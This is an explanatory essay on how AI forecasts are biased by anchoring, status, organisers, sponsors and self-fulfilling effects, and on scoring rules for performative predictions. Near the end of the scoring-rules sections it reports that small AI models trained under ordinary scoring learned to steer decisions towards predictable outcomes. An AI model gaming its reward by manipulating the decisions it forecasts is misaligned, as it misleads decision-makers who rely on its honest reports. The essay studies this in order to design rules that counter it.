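Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number or view they have already been shown. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got a 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

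Anchoring has held up much better than some other famous findings in psychology. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 experimental findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. For anchoring, participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a figure that was clearly too high or too low. The effect was among the largest of the 13, and larger than in the original study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that includes 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors, reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations, so a typical person who has seen the high number gives a higher estimate than about 80 per cent of those who have seen the low one. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, but it was weaker or absent when the number merely happened to be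 in view. A facilitator who asks "Is it more or less than 70 per cent?" will therefore probably shift estimates more than one who happens to be showing slide number 70.

Experiments over 30 years indicate that people also anchor on numbers they are given when making legal decisions, such as how much to award in damages, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. Anchors can shift preferences too. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies on how much people would pay for something or accept for giving it up, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

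Organisers can't solve the problem by screening out people who are easily anchored. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing measures do not reliably identify such people.

### A number from someone important

Participants in the wheel experiment had no reason to treat the wheel's number as evidence about the United Nations. In a workshop, the first number comes from a person who may know something, so moving towards it can be sensible. But people also defer to high-status participants who know no more than they do.

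Klein and colleagues tested how a speaker's identity affects agreement by attributing the same quotation to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Participants agreed with it more when they thought Washington had said it, especially in the United States. However, the experiment varied how much people liked the speaker as well as the speaker's authority, and it asked for an opinion rather than a forecast.

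In face-to-face groups, status also affects who speaks first. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) put one high-status member in a group with three low-status ones. In meetings, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a decision, and those who argued first had more influence. When the same groups used email, participation and influence were more equal. Anderson and Kilduff (2009) gave small groups mathematics problems and found that members overestimated the competence of those with dominant personalities. For 94 per cent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone suggested.

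Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995) found that status differences persisted in computer discussions when members knew one another's status, so moving a discussion online isn't enough to remove them. The finding supports Delphi's use of anonymity, although panellists in a small field may recognise a colleague from the arguments. The experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they show that status can affect influence but not how much it distorts a forecast about 2035.

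Deference to a powerful participant could quickly shift a group's forecast. In a hypothetical example, eleven people estimate what share of European hospitals will use AI to read X-rays in 2030. Ten believe the answer is 30 per cent. The eleventh, the head of a large research institute, says 70 per cent and never changes her answer. In each round, the other ten move a fifth of the way from their current answer towards hers. Their answer rises by 8 points to 38 per cent in the first round, then by 6.4 points to 44.4 per cent in the second.

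| | Each of the ten | Senior member | Group average | Group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 70% | 33.6% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 38% | 70% | 40.9% | 38% |
| After round 2 | 44.4% | 70% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

After *k* rounds, each of the ten stands at 70 − 40 × 0.8^*k* per cent. In two rounds, the group average rises by 13 points, though nobody has presented new evidence, and the senior member's initial opinion goes from accounting for 9 per cent of the average (one eleventh) to 42 per cent.

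Organisers often report the median because a single extreme answer hardly affects it. Here the senior member's answer has little effect on the median at first, but once she has influenced ten other people, the median rises by even more than the average. As with the stubborn panellist in the previous section, the average moves because one person keeps their answer while the others adjust theirs.

### Who sets the agenda?

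Participants can argue freely and still have little influence if someone else has already chosen the questions. *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021) reviews 30 articles on European scenario projects, mostly about land, water, energy and cities. In some projects, the organisers brought nearly finished scenarios and let participants question only small parts of them. Andersen and colleagues warn that this can become "strawman participation", in which people attend but cannot shape the outcome. They also found that researchers often ran a project while acting as experts on its subject. Such a team can influence the result unintentionally by framing the task, steering the discussion and revising the final text.

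A recent AI exercise shows how much organisers can decide. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, held a two-day workshop on how AI could change European innovation and work by 2045. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as 21 experts, but six of them were CEPS staff. All eight authors attended, four as participants, two as facilitators and two as notetakers.

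Before the workshop, CEPS researchers chose four uncertainties and sketched the scenarios that followed from them:

- whether global governance of AI would be coordinated or fragmented
- whether markets or governments would drive research
- whether AI capabilities would grow exponentially or level off
- whether AI would automate human work or augment it

Participants filled in the scenario sketches and challenged one another's reasoning, which substantially changed several scenarios. The organisers had told them that the scenarios were neither predictions nor visions of what anyone wanted. But at the end of the first day, participants voted on which workplace developments were "most likely" to follow from each global scenario, and vice versa. These votes were conditional forecasts, although Aires Gomes and colleagues say the resulting consensus rests on causal structure rather than probability.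 Most participants linked market-driven research with exponential growth and automation, and government-driven research with slower progress and augmentation.

For global governance, the CEPS team combined coordination with the market-driven "doom" path and fragmentation with the government-driven "resilient" one. The reverse was the obvious choice, according to Aires Gomes and colleagues, but the team wanted to avoid an outright dystopia and an outright utopia. This gave the market-driven future global safety standards and the government-driven future international rivalry. On the second day, participants worked out policies for these two futures. The combination of exponential progress and augmented work, which participants had generally considered the most optimistic, was no longer under consideration.

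The team had a reasonable purpose and explains its choice openly in the body of the report, so the organisers' influence on the result is well documented. The summary is less clear. It says that two futures "emerged", which a hurried reader will take to mean that the experts arrived at them. It also says the process "revealed" that Europe's competitiveness will depend less on technological speed than on institutional capacity. That is a forecast, though the organisers say they did not set out to make predictions.

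### What did Google pay for?

The influence of the sponsor is much less clear. Aires Gomes and colleagues never mention Google in the report. The project page, CEPS's *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, lists "Google Foundation" without explaining its role, and includes foresight workshops in the planned activities. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, explains the connection in *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (2023), where he names CEPS as one of the first European recipients of grants from a €5 million fund run by Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm.

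Google money therefore very probably supported the project, though these documents don't show the size of the grant or whether it paid for the workshop. No named participant worked for Google. Two came from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and others came from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Three participants stayed anonymous, including one from the tech sector.

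The evidence shows a conflict of interest, which CEPS should have disclosed in the report, but it doesn't show that the conflict affected the result. Nothing in the documents shows that Google saw a draft, chose a participant or suggested a scenario. The swapped pairing arguably suited Google by making the market-driven future look safer, but Google is unlikely to have requested a future that still included mass displacement of workers, extreme concentration of ownership and proposals for windfall taxes on AI profits.

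Sponsors can also influence the result without editing drafts, by choosing which questions to fund. Walker said the fund's recipients were working on questions such as how AI will affect labour and how to "turbo-charge European innovation". CEPS's workshop was about innovation and labour too, but those are obvious subjects for a European think tank, so the overlap is weak evidence of the fund's influence.

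Google.org has since expanded the programme with another $15 million for think tanks and universities, bringing the total to more than $35 million (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). The new recipients will study work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance. The descriptions of these themes contain assumptions about what is desirable. For example, part of the research concerns the infrastructure and energy needed "to power AI leadership". A recipient could conclude that a country should not seek such leadership, but the wording presupposes that it should. Measuring the funding's effect would require comparing what these institutions study with what similar institutions study without the money.

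Companies also commission forecasts directly. In the speech that announced the CEPS grant, Walker cited a Google-commissioned estimate that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU economy, then called for new legal and policy frameworks. *The European AI innovation opportunity* (Implement Consulting Group, 2025) estimates how much AI could add to European output by 2034. Google supplied data and examples for it but does not endorse the estimates. Neither estimate came from a participatory exercise, but figures like these can easily end up in a workshop's briefing pack and may be the first numbers participants see.

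### Choosing the panel

The choice of panellists can move a forecast even if everyone is honest and nobody defers to others. Suppose people in industry expect 60 per cent of hospitals to use AI for X-rays, and academics expect 30 per cent. A panel of 15 industry members and five academics averages 52.5 per cent, while a panel of five industry members and 15 academics averages 37.5 per cent. Such a gap between the two groups would not be surprising, since business experts were also more optimistic in Tichy's technology surveys.

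Andersen and colleagues found that organisers usually gave vague explanations of how they chose participants, and that only five of the 30 projects explicitly reported including citizens. Those citizens were not always typical. In one project on an Alpine region, the representatives of the general public were mainly teachers and pastors, whom the researchers found by asking people to nominate others. Nominations are a convenient way to find knowledgeable people, but those nominated tend to come from one network.

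Invitations also don't guarantee attendance. A Swedish forestry project invited 70 people to a workshop and 14 came. Many of the intended participants ran small businesses and could not afford unpaid time away from work. Officials, scientists and the staff of large organisations can often attend as part of their jobs, so an open invitation may still produce a panel of professionals.

Some people who do attend say little, so a list of attendees can overstate how many were included. In a project on Slovak forests, about 95 per cent of the minority participants had only a primary education, and bad experiences at earlier public meetings discouraged them from speaking. One said of the other participants, "they won't take our comments seriously anyway".

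One project in the review chose its participants more carefully. The organisers first defined the kinds of people who affect the issue or are affected by it, then set a minimum number for each kind, and only then looked for individuals. This makes it harder to choose friends first and justify the choice later, though organisers still decide which categories to include. Andersen and colleagues did not test whether different participants would have produced different scenarios, so their review shows where panels can become unbalanced but not how much this changes the results.

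### Reporting with a stake in the result

Suppose the institute head in the hospital example also owns shares in a company that sells X-ray software. She privately expects 40 per cent but says 70, because a high forecast may attract public money. If nobody deferred to her, the extra 30 points would raise the average of the eleven answers by only 2.7 points. But if the others move towards her as before, her exaggeration raises the final average by 12.5 points, from 34.2 to 46.7 per cent. Status makes strategic reporting more effective, and the people with the highest status in an industry often have the largest stakes in it.

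For decades, a panel of banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and those estimates determined Libor, an interest rate used in loans and contracts around the world. In 2012, British and American authorities fined Barclays because its traders had asked colleagues to submit estimates that would benefit the traders' own financial positions. The traders did this even though the calculation excluded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates.

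Investigators could prove this because the traders had put their requests in writing. Foresight panels rarely leave such evidence, and an executive's exaggeration looks the same on the form as sincere hope or inside knowledge. Paying panellists for accuracy helps only if the payment is worth more than what they could gain by moving the forecast, a problem discussed in the next section.

### The EU's expert group on AI

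The best-known dispute about industry's influence on European AI policy was about preferences rather than predictions. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. That month Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry had too much influence and that the group included only four ethicists.

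Metzinger helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the phrase "red lines" could be removed, and many industry members objected to the term "non-negotiable". The published guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead.

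Here, unlike in the CEPS case, there is evidence that a text changed and that particular people wanted the change. But that evidence is one member's account, and industry members may not have been the only ones who preferred softer wording. More importantly, the group was bargaining over preferences. Later events could not prove an industry member's opposition to a ban wrong, so it makes little sense to call it biased in the way a forecast can be. The objection is that companies had too many seats in a group where Europeans were deciding what to permit. The bargaining didn't settle the matter, since the EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring.

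Members can use forecasts as arguments in such negotiations. If a member had said that a ban would drive half of Europe's AI companies abroad within three years, that would have been a conditional forecast. Other members could have asked for the evidence and rejected the forecast without taking a position on the ban.

### What insiders know

Keeping people with a stake off the panel would limit their influence, but it would often also exclude knowledge that others don't have. Andersen and colleagues point out that some of the most knowledgeable experts work for the companies, public bodies and campaign groups that have an interest in the outcome. They also report that local participants without expert knowledge sometimes wrote storylines that conflicted with the science. Deference to high-status people can also be partly justified by what they know. In the email experiment by Dubrovsky and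 colleagues, the high-status member dominated meetings most when that person's expertise was relevant to the task.

In the hospital example, the effect of deferring to the senior member depends on who is right. If the true share is 30 per cent, deference increases the error of the group average from 3.6 to 16.7 points. If it is 70 per cent, deference reduces the error from 36.4 to 23.3 points, and without her the panel's error would have been 40 points.

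In Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent AI forecasts, discussed earlier, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. A panel that excluded these leaders because of their interest in optimism would probably have made a worse forecast. But they may be less reliable on other questions, such as how safe their products will be, where they have at least as much reason to be optimistic and less pressure from customers to be right.

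Excluding industry can tilt a panel the other way. The European policy Delphi on AI had few members from industry, and its panellists thought it fairly unlikely that EU rules would drive companies away. They may be right, but hardly any of them would decide whether a company leaves. Executives know much more about whether their companies would leave, but they also have the most to gain from saying they would.

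## Can a forecast be correct if publishing it changes the outcome?

A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome, as long as the forecaster allows for the change. To do that, the forecaster must know how people will react and must want to publish the correct number. The usual rewards for accuracy can give forecasters a reason to publish a different one.

### Prophecies that come true or prevent themselves

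In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. In a footnote, Merton also mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which researchers now usually call a self-defeating prophecy, where people react to a prediction in a way that stops it from coming true.

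When a prediction changes the outcome, the outcome alone can be a poor guide to whether the prediction was good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction looks accurate even if treatment would have saved the patient. A model may also predict that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and staff may respond by arranging follow-up care that prevents the return. That prediction then looks wrong, even though it was useful.

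Cases where people did not act on a prediction can help show whether acting on it made it come true. Merton wrote mainly about racial discrimination in the United States, where white trade unionists kept Black workers out of unions, believing they would break strikes. The exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which suggests that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking it was meant to prevent.

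### Allowing for the reaction

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that a public forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. Simon considered election polls that influence voters, and Grunberg and Modigliani a commodity whose suppliers react to the forecast price. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that both proofs use a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The proofs require the outcome to stay within fixed limits and to change without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

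A published probability can be correct even if publishing it changes the chance of the event. Suppose the event might still happen after a forecast of 0 per cent, and might still not happen after a forecast of 100 per cent. The true probability is then above the forecast in the first case and below it in the second. If the true probability changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the two must be equal at some point. The forecast at that point is called self-consistent because it matches the probability of the event after publication.

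For example, a group publishes a probability *p* that the EU will set up citizen panels on AI by 2030. A higher forecast makes officials take the idea more seriously, so the true probability *q* depends on it:

q = a + bp

Here *a* is the probability if the group publishes a forecast of zero, and *b* is the strength of the forecast's influence. If both are 0.2, a forecast of 50 per cent produces a true probability of 30 per cent, so it is too high. To find the self-consistent forecast, set *q* equal to *p*:

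p = a + bp, so p = a / (1 − b) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%

When *b* is negative, the reaction works against the forecast. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is −0.5, publishing a forecast of 60 per cent lowers the probability to 30 per cent, but a forecast of 40 per cent is self-consistent because it results in a probability of 40 per cent.

The forecaster needs to know *a* and *b*, and Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If officials trusted the group half as much, *b* would be 0.1 and the self-consistent forecast would fall to 22.2 per cent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

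Forecasters can sometimes find the right number by trial and error. If the group starts at 50 per cent, then repeatedly measures the new probability and publishes it, its forecasts will be 50, 30, 26 and 25.2 per cent, approaching 25. This could work for a weekly poll, but nobody can measure the probability of a single event in 2030 after each announcement.

A campaigner who wants the panels has a reason to publish a forecast of 100 per cent instead. That would raise the probability of the panels to 40 per cent, the highest any forecast can achieve in this example, but the forecast would be 60 percentage points too high. AI 2027 disclaims this kind of hopeful prophecy in its footnote about self-fulfilling predictions.

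### When several forecasts would be correct

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers react in this example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent, meaning that if any one of them is published, the chance of a run matches it.

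The newspaper would therefore be right whether it published 10 or 90 per cent, so it would have to choose based on which outcome it prefers. Even a perfectly informed and honest forecaster can't keep prediction and preference apart here. If the newspaper instead kept updating its forecast by trial and error, the result would depend on an arbitrary starting point. A forecast that started at 50 per cent would drift down to 10, while one that started at 70 would drift up to 90.

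A published forecast can change the outcome and still be correct when people want to do what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls these people "trackers" and calls people who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. In a model with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone in the model is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people learn from the announcement what to expect of one another. Companies that invest in AI because they expect their rivals to do so are behaving like trackers.

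### Why the best score can go to the wrong forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² measures the error in the forecast, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, which is greatest when its chance is 50 per cent. If the forecast can't affect *q*, the forecaster can reduce only the error, and does best by reporting *q*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

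If the forecast does affect *q*, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the event more predictable. In the example of the citizen panels, q = 0.2 + 0.2p. Multiplying out the expected score and substituting for *q* gives:

q − 2pq + p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 2p(0.2 + 0.2p) + p² = 0.2 − 0.2p + 0.6p²

This is lowest where its slope, −0.2 + 1.2p, is zero, so the best-scoring forecast is 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7 per cent. Publishing that forecast makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.167, or 23.3 per cent.

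| Published forecast | True probability | Error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (self-consistent) | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 16.7% (best score) | 23.3% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The forecaster gains more from making the panels less likely than they lose by being wrong. Dislike of the panels doesn't explain this, because if the self-consistent forecast had been 75 per cent, the best-scoring report would have been higher, at 83.3 per cent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a general formula for this kind of influence, under which the best report is too extreme unless the self-consistent forecast is 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The error can be serious even if the influence is weak. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is still 0.2, the forecaster scores best by calling the event impossible when its true probability is 10 per cent.

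Fines for misreporting would reduce the problem. In Chan's model, larger fines bring the forecaster's best report closer to the truth, but under a proper scoring rule they usually don't make it fully accurate. Paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying on the fines alone would work, but the auditor would need some independent idea of the true probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a self-consistent forecast (one that matches the probability it produces) strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. If a question has two outcomes and organisers know an upper limit on the forecast's influence, they can design a proper scoring rule that brings the report as close as they like to the probability it produces. However, the rewards become extremely uneven. An expert might gain millions of dollars from accuracy near 67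 per cent but only a few cents near 50 per cent. For questions with more than two outcomes, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2030, in the 2030s, or later or never, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

A large panel weakens the incentive to misreport, because each member has less influence. Suppose 20 people each receive a Brier score for their own answer, and the organisers publish the average. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2 and all 20 reason the same way, each does best by answering 24.7 per cent, very close to the self-consistent 25. Oesterheld and colleagues find something similar for prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, if each trader is small. But a senior member whom the others follow has much more than a twentieth of the influence, and so more reason to misreport.

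### When the forecaster has a stake

A forecaster may also gain from the published number itself, for instance because a high forecast attracts funding. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the report can't affect it, and the forecaster receives *k* times the reported *p* on top of the usual reward for accuracy. The forecaster then wants to make this as large as possible:

kp − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

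Its slope is k − 2(p − q), which is zero when p = q + k/2. With a belief of 30 per cent and a *k* of 0.2, the best report is 40 per cent. The extra ten points lower the accuracy score by 0.01 but add 0.02 through *k*. The forecaster still believes the probability is 30 per cent, so the higher report isn't desirability bias.

Larger rewards for accuracy reduce the exaggeration. If the organisers multiply them by ten, the best report falls from 40 to 31 per cent. The institute head in the hospital example expected 40 per cent and said 70. If she was responding to this kind of incentive, the same increase would lower her answer to 43 per cent.

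Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that when forecasters have a stake in a decision that depends at all on their forecasts, no payment scheme with a limited budget can guarantee the decision that honest answers would have produced. The unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the size of the stakes relative to the budget. In their example, a city asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. One scientist has ties to a construction company and gains from a high estimate, while another owns property that the barriers would make less valuable.

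Consulting more experts helps if the total size of their stakes stays the same. But a larger panel doesn't remove a stake that everyone has, just as it doesn't remove a shared wish. Suppose 20 forecasters split the original reward budget equally, and each gains 0.2 times the published average. Each has one twentieth of the influence on that average but also one twentieth of the original reward for accuracy, so they all still exaggerate by ten points.

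Wüthrich and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where an outsider bribes experts to misreport. A large enough budget for rewarding accuracy can make the bribes cost the outsider more than they are worth.

### Forecasting each policy separately

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which no plain forecast can be correct. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50 per cent. There will be few infections with distancing and many without it, so a forecast of 80 per cent leads to few infections and a forecast of 30 per cent leads to many. Every forecast is wrong because the true probability drops from 100 per cent to zero as the forecast rises above 50 per cent. The 1954 proofs exclude this kind of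 jump.

The forecaster can avoid this by making two conditional forecasts: a 100 per cent chance of many infections without distancing, and a zero per cent chance with it. The government reads them and chooses distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast for distancing is correct. Publishing the forecasts changes which policy the government chooses, but not what would happen under either policy.

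Conditional forecasts are also more useful here. Suppose the government reacted gradually, so that the chance of distancing always equalled the forecast probability. A plain forecast of 50 per cent would then be self-consistent. But a government that relied on it would have only a 50 per cent chance of introducing distancing, even though the measure was certain to work.

This solution works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the policy. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home, the number of infections without a distancing policy again depends on what the forecaster publishes. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the condition blocks every connection between forecast and outcome.

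Hidden common causes can create such a connection too. Suppose officials also see confidential hospital reports. If they impose distancing despite a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably alarming, and infections may be higher than distancing alone would suggest. If they impose it after an alarming forecast, the reports may not have been alarming. The same policy is then associated with different outcomes depending on the forecast.

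### Honest advice about the option nobody chose

Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may score better with an incorrect one. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 for forecasts that people use to choose an action. In an AI policy version of their example, a ministry will fund whichever of two retraining programmes is more likely to succeed. Programme A has a 50 per cent chance and programme B has 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the ministry funds A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20 per cent for A, the ministry funds B, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The ministry never discovers that the forecast for A was false, because it never runs that programme.

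Othman and Sandholm proved that, with one forecaster and a decision-maker who always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts. Later work showed that choosing at random can restore the incentive to be honest, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. Few ministries would agree to this, because they would sometimes have to fund a bad programme.

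*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making forecasters compete instead. At least two forecasters make conditional forecasts, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. They no longer gain by steering the ministry towards a predictable programme, because this would raise their rivals' scores just as much.

Suppose both forecasters say that A has a 20 per cent chance, and the ministry uses the more favourable forecast for each programme. If one forecaster switches to the honest 50 per cent, the ministry funds A. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster wins by 0.09. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. They also have no reason to lie about the other options, though small errors there may not be penalised.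 Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum competition achieves this.

The proof assumes that the forecasters all have the same information, which is rarely true of a panel. Hudson also trained small AI models in an artificial setting with eight possible actions. Under ordinary scoring, the models learned to steer decisions towards predictable outcomes, while models that competed did not. Competition wouldn't remove an outside stake, though. Two forecasters who own shares in the company behind programme B would still have a reason to understate A's prospects.

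Boeken and colleagues offer two other remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This makes the forecaster want the ministry to choose well, but the ministry must state in advance how much it values each outcome. Doing so is reasonable for a hospital operation but much harder for AI policy, where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

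The other remedy is to correct the score for unpredictability. In the citizen panel example, this would remove *q*(1 − *q*) from the expected Brier score and leave only the error, so 25 per cent would become the best report. The organisers don't know *q*, but they can estimate the correction if they observe several outcomes under the same forecast and policy. A hospital can do this with hundreds of patients, but the EU can't, because it will make each major decision about AI only once.

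### Why conditioning on policy is not enough for AI

Suppose a panel forecasts whether AI will be able to do most AI research by 2032, first assuming that the United States requires licences for training large models, then assuming that it doesn't. A high forecast might persuade the government to require licences, but the panel has already made a forecast for that case. AI forecasts also affect investment and where people choose to work, however. If investors build more data centres and engineers change jobs because they expect rapid progress, they can speed it up under either policy. An alarming forecast might instead draw researchers into safety work and slow progress down.

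Suppose the probability is 0.2 + 0.2p with licences and 0.4 + 0.2p without them, where *p* is the published forecast for that policy. The self-consistent conditional forecasts are 25 and 50 per cent. A panel that ignored its own influence would publish 20 and 40 per cent. Both forecasts would be too low, and the panel would also underestimate the effect of licences, which is what the government most needs to know.

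A broadly worded condition creates a similar problem. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying a dish. The forecast can then influence what the professor orders, and so whether the meal is a success. "Licences for large models" could likewise mean a short form or a two-year inspection, and an alarming forecast may make the stricter version more likely.

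The panel could add investment, staffing and the details of the law to its conditions. If each had three levels, the panel would have to make 27 forecasts instead of two, and it could compare at most one of them with what happened.

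## Have AI forecasts changed AI policy?

Officials have read AI forecasts and cited them, but there is little evidence that a forecast changed a government's decision, and hardly any that such a decision then changed how AI developed. Anyone who wants to show that a forecast affected the future through policy has to establish four things:

1. Someone published the forecast early enough for officials to use it.
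2. Officials cited it or said they had read it.
3. They then made a different decision from the one they would have made without it.
4. The decision changed the outcome that the forecast described.

Speeches and hearings leave transcripts, so the second step is fairly easy to check. The third and fourth depend on what would have happened without the forecast, which nobody can observe. Dates can still rule out some claims of influence, because a forecast can't have caused a policy that predates it.

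### A forecast that an industry planned around

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe how AGI forecasts can influence AI development by changing expectations. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed AI up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. The report compares this with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The American chip industry's association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned around those roadmaps. Moore said his observation had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind.

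Moore's law has a better-documented influence on planning than any AI forecast. Industry roadmaps show that companies planned around it, and chips kept improving roughly on schedule for decades. But nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without it, and companies rather than governments made many of the decisions. Moore's law also gave engineers a number they could check every couple of years. AGI has no agreed threshold, so governments and companies can plan around the same date while expecting different things to happen then.

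### What did Vance take from AI 2027?

The AI 2027 scenario came out on 3 April 2025, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. In May, US Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *AI #117*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race that Vance had described. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

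Vance had read AI 2027 but evidently did not accept the pace it predicted, since he said in the same interview that he expected a "relatively slow pace of change". He thought AI would make truck drivers safer and better paid rather than put them out of work, and he worried more about teenagers befriending chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity.

The administration's policy didn't change direction either. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, Vance set out a doctrine at a summit in Paris. The National Interest's *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine* sums it up as American leadership and resistance to "regulatory overreach". The United States didn't sign the summit's declaration on safe and ethical AI, but China did (Fortune, 2025). In July the administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI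 Race*, the plan presents AI as a contest that will bring overwhelming advantages to whichever country dominates.

The best candidate for a decision changed by AI 2027 is the administration's move, within weeks of the scenario's publication, to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. The AI Futures Project took the move as a sign that officials were "not totally immune" to good advice about AI, but did not say that AI 2027 had prompted it. The evidence is thinner still outside the United States. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the scenario had attracted attention in political circles around the world, which is not evidence that it changed any decisions. AI 2027 has therefore reached the second step, but there is no evidence so far that it has reached the third.

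### Did AI 2027 feed a race with China?

Some critics think AI 2027 did influence officials, but in the wrong direction. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people read the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. In the story, Chinese AI is always dangerous and only American AI might be safe, so making AI safe and making America win are the same thing. Gyges takes Vance's answer about a pause as proof that the scenario "failed completely" to make him seriously consider one.

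A commenter replied that American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, and that getting a vice-president to discuss a pause was an achievement for one piece of writing. The dates support the first point. The second is harder to assess, because Vance might have given the same answer without reading the piece. His answer is also weak evidence for Gyges's claim, since Douthat's question had already mentioned the arms race.

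The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that it does not want its story to come true, but that addresses only its motives, and Gyges's criticism is about the story's effects. The project also published *Why America Wins*, which defends the prediction that the United States would stay ahead. *Why America Wins* estimates that the country had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, and adds that the White House could tighten export controls once it took the possibility of an arms race more seriously. A reader who wants America to win could easily take that as advice.

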